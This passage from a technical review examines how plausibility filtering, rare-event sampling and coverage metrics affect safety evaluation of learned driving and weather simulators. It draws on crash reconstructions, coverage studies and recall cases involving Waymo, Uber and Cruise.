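Suppose 10% of similar traffic conflicts end in a collision, and a developer includes ten copies of every collision but only one of every safe ending. For every 100 conflicts, the training data then contain 100 collisions and 90 safe endings, so an ideal model would learn a collision chance of 53%. If the developer instead copies all the conflicts ten times, the chance stays at 10%. Adding near misses along with crashes, in realistic proportions, should therefore reduce false alarms. Reweighting the examples can also correct the proportions, but only if the developer knows how often such conflicts end in a crash.

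Without such a correction, the model may still be useful for training a policy, but not for estimating crash rates.

### Screening synthetic hazards

Developers often check synthetic hazards for plausibility before using them, so a filter can remove the events they meant to add. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* screens its videos with a vision-language model whose instructions list seven kinds of fault, including "shape distortion" and "temporal discontinuity". A car that crumples and spins within a few frames could seem to show both faults.

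The traffic model in *World Engine* applies a stricter rule during sampling. At each step, the system separates overlapping road users, smooths their paths and pulls them towards the nearest lane. This should remove vehicles that merge into each other or drift across a pavement because of a modelling error. It could also prevent the model from generating events that the tested car might have to react to, such as a collision between two other cars or a lorry skidding off the road. The system then checks every candidate sample for physical plausibility, but the main text doesn't give the criteria or the share of samples that fail.

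Alet and colleagues also screen their forecasts, deleting any newly formed cyclone that lasts 2.5 days or less because they consider such a short life physically implausible. Some real tropical storms are that brief, so the rule probably removes a few realistic cyclones, although the most destructive ones usually last longer. The rule doesn't affect cyclones that already exist when the forecast begins.

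*ScenePilot* (2026) describes a generator of dangerous driving scenarios (not the ScenePilot-4K dataset). Its plausibility measure counts physically invalid frames but leaves out the last 0.8 seconds before an unavoidable collision, so it is less likely to penalize a crash for being violent. By this measure, the generator produced fewer invalid frames than an earlier one, ChatScene, while causing more collisions. A developer could use the same exemption in a filter, so that a scenario has to develop realistically but isn't rejected for its ending. The final moments would then need a separate test, such as the momentum check, which a violent crash can pass if it obeys the laws of motion.

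## Rare-event sampling inside a learned simulator

A hazard that survives filtering may still appear so rarely in a world model's rollouts that an engineer never sees it. Statisticians have long had methods that can sample such events with far fewer runs, and researchers have begun to use them inside learned weather models. However, these methods estimate the simulator's failure rate, which may differ from the real one.

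Plain simulation is slow because nearly every run ends safely. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability *p* with a relative error of ε:

*N* ≈ 1 / (*p*ε²).

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 runs with a 10% error takes about 10 million runs. Those runs would contain around 100 failures, and chance would typically shift that count up or down by about ten. A single sample from cBottle, NVIDIA's climate model, takes about 15 seconds on a fast graphics processor, so 10 million samples would take one processor nearly five years. A car developer would also have to repeat the test after each software update.

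### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for the change. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the simulator generates rollout *x*, and let *F* be the set of rollouts that end in failure. The engineer draws rollouts from another distribution, *g*, in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight of *q*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). The average weight is the failure rate under the original simulator:

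P_q(*F*) = E_g[1_F(*x*) *q*(*x*) / *g*(*x*)].

Here 1_F is 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it doesn't, and E_g is the average over rollouts drawn from *g*. Taking this average multiplies each term by *g*(*x*), which cancels the *g*(*x*) in the weight.

Suppose a van pulls out and causes a crash in one simulated run in 100,000. The engineer changes the simulator so that this happens in one run in ten. Each crash is now 10,000 times too common, so it gets a weight of 0.0001. A thousand runs contain about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. This is about as precise as 10 million runs of the original simulator. In real problems the weights vary, and one crash with a very large weight can dominate the estimate. The changed simulator must also be able to generate every kind of failure that the original can.

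O'Kelly and colleagues used this method to test driving policies among five other cars on a simulated stretch of Californian motorway. The other cars followed a traffic model trained on NGSIM recordings. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set limit. To find a suitable *g*, they ran 5,000 simulations, shifted the distribution towards the most dangerous ones, and repeated this for up to 100 rounds. In the final distribution, the other cars tended to box in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

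This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For one of the rarest events, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimated rate of about 20 per million, with a standard error of 9. This is compatible with the estimate from 1.3 million plain runs, which was 12 per million with a standard error of 3. However, the count of weighted runs excludes those used to find *g*, which could number 500,000.

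The danger measure also affected which failures the search found. The researchers calculated time to collision from the centre of the car and stopped each simulation at contact. A car's side is closer to its centre than its front is, so sideswipes got lower values than head-on or rear-end crashes, and the search found many sideswipes.

### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common steps. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are increasingly dangerous levels, each of which a run has to reach before the next, then

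P(*F*) = P(*L*₁) × P(*L*₂ | *L*₁) × … × P(*F* | *L*_last).

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes a version that chooses the levels as it runs. The program simulates a batch of runs, ranks them by how close they came to danger, and replaces the safest with copies of the rest. It then makes small random changes to the copies, using an acceptance rule to keep them consistent with the simulator's probabilities. It records the share of runs that passed each level and repeats the process until enough runs fail.

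Five steps that each keep 10% of the runs give a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all the copies were independent, 4,500 runs per step would give an overall error of 10%. That is 22,500 runs in total, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. In practice the method needs more runs because copies resemble their originals. If all the survivors descend from a few early runs, they may also show only one type of failure.

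Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that the plain method would need. OpenPilot had already covered more than 10 million miles on real roads. At the estimated rate, it would have failed about 8,000 times, yet the researchers mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Human supervision may explain the difference, because the driver can often take over in time. The estimate also applies only to OpenPilot in that simulator, where the behavior of the surrounding traffic was learned from one set of recordings.

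### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most probable way for a system to fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*_t, *a*_t), subject to *s*_t ∈ *E*.

Each *s* is a state of the simulation, each *a* is a disturbance such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movement, and *E* is the set of failures. A search program chooses the disturbances one step at a time. Over many runs, it learns which fairly probable disturbances lead to a collision.

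Researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. Early versions of the search tended to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to keep finding the same types. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generator to produce many different failures of a simulated car at a crossroads.

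Finding the most probable failure doesn't give the failure rate. Suppose the most probable crash has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If no other crash is possible, that is also the failure rate, but if there are 10,000 different crashes with about the same chance, the rate is about one in 100,000. Estimating the rate requires adding up the probabilities of all the failures, using importance sampling, splitting or a similar method.

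### Why sampling cannot repair the simulator

In the importance-sampling formula, the sampling distribution *g* cancels but the simulator's distribution *q* remains, so the weights correct for how the engineer sampled the simulator but not for errors in the simulator. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and filtering has cut the simulator's rate to a fifth of that, the sampler will return about one in 500,000. With a relative standard error of 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in 625,000 to one in 420,000. This excludes the true rate, and further runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

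Rare-event sampling inside a learned simulator can be more misleading than plain simulation. Finding no failures in 10,000 plain runs clearly leaves the failure rate uncertain, but a narrow interval around a rate of one in 500,000 looks like a finished measurement.

If the failure has zero probability under *q*, none of the methods can find it. In importance sampling, the engineer can choose a *g* that generates the failure, but every such rollout gets a weight of zero. In splitting, the runs reach some level, but no copy gets past it. In adaptive stress testing, no permitted sequence of disturbances ends in that failure. A neural network rarely assigns an event zero probability, but the probability can be so small that a search would find a glitch first.

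*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that sets out this limit for diffusion models. The method steers a group of samples towards a rare event as the model removes noise from them, and keeps a weight for each sample. The resulting estimate of the event's probability under the model is correct on average, however badly the steering works. As the denoising steps become finer, the estimate approaches the event's probability in the data, but only if the network has learned the score exactly. Even then, if the training data were filtered, it would approach the event's rate in the filtered data.

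In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues made the same point about driving, writing that the estimated probability is "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated.

### Checks against the same emulator

Several groups have used these methods with weather and climate emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for physics-based models. Some checked their estimates only against the same emulator. That check can show that the sampling works, but not that the emulator is accurate.

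Subedi and colleagues estimated the chance of an extremely hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest of North America and compared their results with about 10 million plain samples from the same emulator. For an event with a probability of about one in 72,000, their estimate was 4% higher than the plain one, and plain sampling would have needed about 1,400 times as much computing to match its precision. For an event with a probability of about one in 320, it would have needed only nine times as much.

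Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, estimated how often Atlantic cyclones would form under the conditions present at 98 times in the 2022 season. They used forward flux sampling, a form of splitting with fixed levels, in their emulator SDL-WXFormer, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2021.

They first measured how often the lowest pressure in the region fell to 1,000 hPa. From the saved states, they launched new runs until 2,000 had reached 987.2 hPa, then did the same for 984.7, 981.2 and finally 975 hPa, roughly the strength of a weak hurricane. For conditions a day before Hurricane Earl formed, the calculation was

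0.0837 × 0.258 × 0.679 × 0.596 × 0.359 ≈ 0.0031 per day,

or about one cyclone in 320 simulated days. The first factor is the number of crossings of 1,000 hPa per day, and the others are the chances of reaching each further level. The smallest of these, 0.258, shows that the early organisation of the storm was the main obstacle. For conditions two days before Ian became a tropical storm, the last step was hardest, with a chance of 0.102.

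Schreck and colleagues compared these rates with direct counts of cyclones from the first stage of the same simulations. The ratio averaged 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across the 98 cases. The method needed 3 to 140 times less computing than direct counting, and saved most when cyclones were rarest. The researchers state that this agreement does not test the rates against the observed climate. If the emulator makes cyclones too rare, both rates will be too low and the ratio will still be close to 1.

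### Checks against outside evidence

In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) steered the climate emulator cBottle towards September cyclones near Miami. Steering made cyclones about ten times as common, and after importance weighting the estimate agreed with the emulator's normal rate. At the strictest threshold, plain sampling found six cyclones in more than 4,600 samples and steered sampling found 38, but the weights varied so much that the relative uncertainty fell only from 41% to 34%. Each weighted sample also took 33 times as long to produce, so plain sampling was still more efficient overall.

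The researchers also counted cyclones in ERA5. With cBottle's originally published parameters, the emulator's cyclone rates were below those in ERA5 at every threshold. Averaging the parameters over training removed this gap, according to the program that detected cyclones. But when the researchers measured wind speed instead, strong winds near Miami were still rarer in cBottle than in ERA5. Better sampling inside the emulator could not have revealed either problem.

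In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues provide the clearest test of the argument by using an emulator and a physics-based model together. They trained the emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model. They then started 400 PlaSim runs from nearly the same state on 2 July and looked for week-long heatwaves in early August over France and, in a separate experiment, over the American Midwest.

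From late July, the emulator made 100 quick forecasts for each run every five days. The algorithm copied the runs with the hottest forecasts, stopped many of the others, and adjusted the weights. PlaSim generated all the weather used in the estimate, and the emulator only helped choose which runs to copy. PlaSim needs little enough computing power that the researchers could also make 50,000 direct runs as a reference. In the table, a 1,000-year heatwave is one that occurs in one run in 1,000 from the chosen starting state.

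| Method | Runs | Agreement with the 50,000 direct PlaSim runs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim, plain | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| PlaSim, copying the runs that are hottest now | 400 | Levels off after about 100 years |
| PlaSim, copying the runs with the hottest forecasts | 400 | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
| Statistical extrapolation from plain PlaSim runs | 400 | Consistent, but with up to four times the uncertainty |
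| Emulator alone, plain | 50,000 | Wrong even for heatwaves expected every few decades |

The emulator alone had as many runs as the reference, so its errors didn't come from too little sampling. It matched the reference for France at about 2,000 years only because the two curves happened to cross there. But it ranked runs well enough to guide the search. The combined method produced examples of 10,000-year heatwaves with less than a hundredth of the computing, although for France it made the estimated probability only 10 to 25 times more precise.

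The search in the second row used a poorly chosen score. Current temperature is a poor predictor of a heatwave two weeks later, so the search copied the wrong runs, and its results falsely suggested an upper limit on how hot a heatwave could get. An evaluator of self-driving cars could make a similar mistake by copying only the runs in which two cars are already close together.

The experiment by Lancelin and colleagues shows that a physics-based model can supply probabilities that an emulator gets wrong, provided the physics-based model is right. They did not test whether PlaSim, the physics-based model they used, gives realistic rates. The emulator was trained on unfiltered data, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

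### Storms made by gradient descent

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for extreme storms without estimating a probability. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and looked for small changes in the weather that would have made it turn towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, which combines equations for atmospheric motion with learned corrections.

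Because NeuralGCM is differentiable, a program can calculate how each change in the starting weather would affect the pressure at a chosen place two days later. Hakim and Agrawal repeated this calculation 1,000 times, each time adjusting the starting weather to deepen the storm near the coast where Sandy struck. They penalised large changes to the starting weather and unrealistically rapid changes in the first hour. In the resulting simulation, Hurricane Fiona turned west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The same method produced similar storms from four other hurricanes.

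A search like this could exploit a flaw in the model instead of finding a realistic storm, so Hakim and Agrawal made several checks. Two versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids and separately trained corrections produced similar storms, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. The cold air that helped strengthen the storm was close to the limit of weather-balloon records for the time of year. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar average size, and none came near this result. If such storms had a probability of 0.3% or more under those random changes, at least one would probably have appeared, but 1,000 forecasts are too few to show how far below 0.3% the probability is. None of the model versions can resolve a hurricane's core, and Hakim and Agrawal recommend repeating the test in more detailed physics-based models.

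### What search can still contribute

A search can be useful even if the simulated rate of a hazard is wrong. Suppose filtering lowers the hazard's rate in the model from one in 100,000 to one in 500,000. Splitting might still find it within tens of thousands of runs, and an engineer can then fix the car's response without knowing the exact rate. O'Kelly and colleagues defend their method partly on the grounds that it can still identify dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate.

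Real data can sometimes supply the missing probability as well. Suppose a dangerous lead-up, such as a van pulling out, occurs in one of every 10,000 real situations and ends in a crash 10% of the time, so the crash rate is one in 100,000. If a filter makes the lead-up five times rarer in the simulator but doesn't change how often it ends in a crash, the simulator's crash rate is one in 500,000. An engineer can recover the correct rate by counting lead-ups in unfiltered driving logs and multiplying their frequency by the simulator's 10% crash chance.

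If the filter has instead removed crashes and cut the 10% to 2%, counting lead-ups doesn't help. The engineer would need data on how often such situations really end in a crash, or another simulator that gets that rate right. Physics-based models are better suited to this role in weather than in driving, because no equation gives the chance that a tired driver will fail to brake, even though equations can predict how two cars move after an impact.

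### Plausibility limits inside the search

A search without limits may find crashes in which pedestrians move impossibly fast or a car appears from nowhere. But limits can also reject real hazards, as training-data filters can.

If an evaluator discards every failure that looks implausible, it estimates P_q(*F* ∩ *A*) instead of P_q(*F*), where *A* is the set of rollouts that pass the plausibility check. A check that rejects 80% of realistic crashes would reduce a simulated rate of one in 500,000 to one in 2.5 million. The drop would be smaller if the same check had already been used to filter the training data, because most of the crashes the simulator learned to produce would pass it.

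Schreck and colleagues needed such a check because their emulator produced false low-pressure centres near mountains, and because storms from outside the tropics sometimes entered the region. They required each cyclone to have a warm core, as tropical cyclones do. At the last level, this rejected about 43% of storms on average and up to 93% in the least favourable conditions. They set the limits by inspecting examples and accepted doubtful cases, which reduces the risk of losing real cyclones. But the direct counts also used the warm-core requirement, so we can't tell from their agreement with the sampled rates whether the requirement removed too many storms.

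A softer limit can restrict the search without ruling out any behavior. O'Kelly and colleagues allowed the average of each of the 404 adjustable parameters in their driver model to move by at most 0.01, partly to keep the drivers reasonably human. Their sampler could still draw any driver that the original model could, so the estimate remained correct in principle. But a crash that required very unusual driving might not appear in 100,000 runs, and the estimate would then be too low.

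Adaptive stress testing has a built-in limit of this kind because it favours failures that have a high probability in the simulator. If filtering has made one type of crash five times too rare, the search will rank it below other crashes that are less common in reality, and an engineer working down the list may never reach it.

The storm experiment shows how much the strength of a limit can matter. With no penalty on changes to the starting weather, Hakim and Agrawal's search reached 896 hPa. It reached 919 hPa with their standard penalty, 940 with five times that penalty, and 950 with ten times. An infinite penalty would reproduce the original forecast, with Fiona near Nova Scotia. They describe the choice of penalty as arbitrary and leave it to the user.

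An evaluator of self-driving cars could run the search at several settings and report how the failures change. The evaluator could also keep the rejected failures for a person to review, which is practical if the search produces only a few hundred.

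## How much real danger simulators cover

A search inside a simulator can only find hazards that the simulator can produce, so developers also need to know which real hazards it leaves out. Coverage is the share of real-world hazards that a dataset or simulator can represent. Nobody has a complete list of real hazards, so researchers compare test scenarios with crash records, try to rebuild known crashes in simulation, or estimate statistically how much they have not yet seen.

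### Full coverage without a crash

A dataset can get a perfect coverage score without containing any collisions. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, used drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the test car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another car cutting in. They then gave the scenarios 18 tags, such as "truck" or "decelerating". If *N* is the number of scenarios with a given tag in a given category, their score is

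coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* × 18 × 10),

where the sum runs over all 180 combinations. A combination that appears at least *n* times counts in full, and one that appears half as often counts half.

For *n* = 10 the score was 100%, because even the rarest combination appeared 12 times. But none of the ten categories is a collision. The score shows that the recordings contain the listed kinds of driving, so it depends on what is on the list.

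De Gelder and colleagues also measured the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario. It was about 75%, and adding a single category for driving with no car ahead would have raised it to 100%. They warn that very broad categories can reach full coverage while missing important information. They also distinguish the conditions a car is designed for, called its operational design domain, from the conditions it meets on the road.

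### Scenario catalogues and crash records

Crash records provide a list of dangerous events that the developer did not write. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Mining for Level 4 Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, started from 223,552 crashes that Korean police recorded in 2014. They selected 2,824 on main city roads and 4,166 at intersections on those roads. They used software to find the most informative words in the officers' descriptions, and used those words to write 16 test scenarios for road sections and 38 for intersections.

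The scenarios matched 43.69% of the road-section crashes and 27.63% of the intersection crashes, or about a third overall. Park and colleagues checked the scenarios against the same crash records they had used to write them, so the share could be lower for new crashes. Some of the unmatched two-thirds are crashes they deliberately left out, such as those in which another driver runs into the back of the automated car.

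The number of scenarios in a catalogue is a poor measure of how many crashes it covers. One scenario, a car changing lanes in front of the test car, matched 22.7% of the road-section crashes, more than the other 15 together. Three of the intersection scenarios matched 0.00%.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports a more demanding comparison. It describes the catalogue of more than 13,000 scenarios that Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo's engineers listed combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts, then checked the list against American crash databases to confirm that it included every known type of crash. They also studied recordings of ordinary drivers' crashes and near-crashes.

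Waymo's engineers then compared the catalogue with events from the company's road tests. When a test driver had taken control, they simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict, and 106 (25%) were not in the catalogue. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not included. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps.

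This is one of the few direct measurements of missing coverage, and the lead-ups were real even though the collisions were simulated. With 419 events, the true share was probably between 21% and 30%. The result is compatible with the earlier check against crash databases, because a catalogue can include every broad type of crash and still lack many of the specific situations. A police record may show only that a car pulled out of a driveway, while a test scenario also needs a path, a speed and perhaps a parked van blocking the view.

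Coverage also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely to encounter more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, where the company already operated. A scenario catalogue adequate for Chandler therefore needed additions for San Francisco, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd.

A simulator can include the right types of crash in the wrong proportions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares generated crashes with American crash statistics in five broad categories. The total variation distance was 0.093, so about 9% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the statistics. Without the vision-language model that chose a likely conflict for each scene, the distance was 0.281. That model's instructions included the real crash statistics,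 so the close match doesn't show that the generator learned the proportions from driving data. Even the full system produced too many lane-change crashes, because the ordinary scenes it started from contained many cars in neighbouring lanes.

Researchers who build scenarios from crash records often don't address coverage. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found no explicit discussion of coverage in the crash-record studies it examined.

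### Rebuilding real crashes

Reconstruction tests whether a simulator can reproduce a particular crash. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) used 100 random crash reports from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Its program downloads a map of the site, uses a language model to estimate where each vehicle started, and runs the crash in the CARLA simulator. A reconstruction succeeds if the vehicles travel in the reported directions, collide within five metres of the reported place, and hit each other at roughly the reported points of contact.

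| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Site has an overpass, a tunnel or similar, which the map conversion flattens | 17 |
| Incomplete information | 10 |
| Inconsistent crash location | 8 |
| Simulation ran but did not reproduce the collision | 13 |
| Crash reproduced | 52 |

The 52% success rate applies only to two-vehicle crashes. The program does not yet handle pedestrians, cyclists or crashes with more than two vehicles. The reports come from a database of fatal crashes, which helps explain why 23 of the 52 reconstructions are head-on collisions and only three are rear-end.

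The program also has a plausibility filter that discards any report placing the crash outside the road, because the location is either wrong or somewhere the program can't simulate, such as a car park. The filter prevents false reconstructions, but it discards real crashes in car parks along with clerical errors.

A successful reconstruction gets the location and impact right, but the drivers' behaviour beforehand is partly guesswork. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) argues that it is still unclear whether simulations built from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim. CARLA is a traditional simulator, and the nearest equivalent test for learned world models is the Wisconsin group's test on 100 dashcam crashes.

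### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Crash records can't show directly what is missing from them, but they contain a clue. If many of the recorded events are the only ones of their type, there are probably more types still to come. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula as part of their work on German ciphers during the Second World War. If *f*₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among *N* records, then

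chance that the next record is a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *N*.

If a developer has 1,000 recorded events, and 30 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 30/1,000, or 3%. This is because a record taken out at random has a 3% chance of being one of those 30, and its type would then be new to someone who had only the other 999.

The 3% is the probability that an event belongs to a missing type, so it doesn't show how many types are missing. There could be a few fairly common ones or thousands of very rare ones. The 3% is also an estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/*N* for *N* records. With 1,000 records, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is almost as large as the estimate. With 100,000 records, it is at most about 0.25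 points.

Most new types will be harmless, so a safety engineer would want to count only the hazardous ones. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) shows that the formula also works for a chosen subset. If six of the 30 unique events are hazards, the chance that the next event is a new type of hazard is about 0.6%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably, or never.

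The formula assumes that the records are independent draws from the conditions the developer cares about. Driving logs often break this assumption. If seven cars from one fleet pass the same unusual roadworks on the same day, the type appears seven times and no longer counts as unique, although the developer has observed only one site. Similarly, an estimate based on logs from careful drivers applies only to what careful drivers will record next.

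Plausibility filtering can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a filter deletes 24 of the 30 unique events because they look strange. The developer now has 976 records with six unique events, and the estimated chance of a new type falls from 3% to 0.6%. The database looks more complete, even though it contains 24 fewer types.

But leaving everything in can make the estimate too high, since a tracking error may look like nothing else in the data and count as a new type. *NOVA* (2026), which applies the formula to AI-generated discoveries, makes a similar point about invalid results and treats the estimate as an upper limit on the valid ones. A sensible approach would be to calculate the estimate before filtering and have someone inspect the unique events, which number only 30 in this example.

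Even an accurate estimate may show a gap that is too expensive to close. Suppose there are 1,000 types of hazard, each occurring once per billion kilometres. Together they occur once per million kilometres, but a fleet that has driven 100 million kilometres will have met only about 95 of the 1,000 types. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a long tail of rare events like this, finding enough of the unknown hazards might be economically infeasible.

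### What Gen-NCAP includes

Simulation benchmarks create hazards instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Gen-NCAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues built 300 scenarios of eight types from 47 city scenes recorded in the nuScenes dataset. They modelled the scenarios partly on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings. For each scenario, a user describes a hazard in words, one model creates a 3D object, and a language model plans its size and path. A video model then cleans up the images, and the driving system under test reacts to them.

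The table gives the results for four published driving models. The descriptions use Euro NCAP's meanings where the benchmark's codes match its abbreviations, and otherwise give the most likely reading of the code. The scenario counts are inferred from the published collision rates, which correspond to whole numbers of collisions only if the scenario types have these sizes and add up to 300 scenarios.

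| Type of hazard | Scenarios | Collisions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 36 | 72–81% |
| Slower car ahead | 18 | 89–94% |
| Braking car ahead | 25 | 64–76% |
| Car from the side | 23 | 57–65% |
| Oncoming car | 35 | 80–94% |
| Pedestrian | 44 | 89–100% |
| Object in the road | 80 | 89–98% |
| Animal | 39 | 87–97% |

Overall, the models crashed in 85 to 88% of scenarios. This reveals serious weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often they would crash on the road, because the designers chose scenarios in which danger was already close. Objects and animals also make up 40% of the scenarios, so the mix doesn't represent real crashes either.

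Gen-NCAP covers some hazards that ordinary logs rarely contain, and users can add new ones by describing them. But the published method creates danger by adding or moving objects, and does not flood roads or change tyre grip. The codes include no separate type for cyclists or motorcyclists, and none for a closed road or a second collision after the first. The 47 scenes also have little variety in road layout. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing driving models on eight kinds of threat, but passing it would be little evidence that a model can handle the situations in the following official records.

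### Waymo's flooded roads and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that no one was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems.

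Waymo had foreseen this hazard, and its software could recognize dangerous floodwater, but on faster roads the software slowed the car when it should have stopped it. The recall report doesn't explain why Waymo didn't find the problem in testing. The simulator may have lacked deep floods, its floods may have looked right but not stopped or moved the car as real water would, or engineers may never have run the test.

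As an interim measure, Waymo stopped its cars from operating when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. This reduces the danger, but it also shrinks the operational design domain. A coverage score based on that domain could therefore rise even if the simulator contained no more floods than before.

Waymo's other recall concerned freeway construction zones and affected 3,871 systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognize the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving and had updated all its driverless cars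 by 29 June.

Construction zones are common, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so this too was foreseen but mishandled. The second reason suggests that simulators may lack some combinations of hazards. A simulator might contain many construction zones and many freeway obstacles but few scenes in which avoiding an obstacle means entering a construction zone. Waymo's 2022 catalogue can't resolve this question, because the San Francisco and Phoenix service it describes was limited to roads of up to 30 mph.

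### The Uber and Cruise crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

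This situation was foreseeable. People cross away from crosswalks every day, and the scenarios that Park and colleagues drew from police records include jaywalking both at intersections and between them, so a comparison with crash records would have revealed the gap. The NTSB's finding doesn't establish whether Uber's engineers overlooked the possibility or dismissed it as unlikely.

The car also had a rule that resembles a plausibility filter. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second because Uber was concerned about false alarms. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. The rule involved the same trade-off between false alarms and real dangers, although it affected the car's braking rather than any training data. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate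 safety procedures among the contributing factors.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to move out of traffic after side impacts. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after this kind of crash.

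Cruise had foreseen collisions involving its cars and had planned a response, but the response was wrong for a person trapped under the car. Cruise apparently had not foreseen that particular sequence. In its recall filing, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise made the estimate after the crash, so the figure isn't evidence that anyone had earlier dismissed the event as too unlikely.

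Several of the coverage methods would have missed this crash. Salsabil and Elbaum's reconstructions exclude pedestrians, and the Korean scenarios involve only one other road user at a time. The motorway study by O'Kelly and colleagues stops each simulation at first contact, so it can't show what a car does afterwards. A world model trained on clips cut at the moment of impact would have the same gap.

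### Records that could implicate a filter

These cases reveal gaps in coverage, design assumptions and responses to known dangers, but nobody has shown that filtering a world model's training data caused any of them. The cars' driving software made the mistakes, and the official findings don't mention a world model that failed to predict them.

To show that a filter contributed to the flooded-road failure, for example, an investigator would first need raw recordings showing that Waymo had footage of similar floods before it trained a world model. The filter's log would have to show that it rejected those clips, and why. Software and test records would then have to connect the model trained on the remaining data to the decision to release the car's software. If engineers had never used the model to test driving through water, its inability to simulate floods would not have affected that decision.

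The investigator would also need to retrain the model with the rejected clips restored and run both versions from the same starting scenes. If only the retrained version showed the car losing control in deep water, the filter probably caused the gap in the simulator. The investigator would still need to show that a simulated failure would have led Waymo to change the software.

Only the developer is likely to have most of these records, and a recall report doesn't have to include them. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but that field is blank in both Waymo reports.

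## World models in use as safety evaluators

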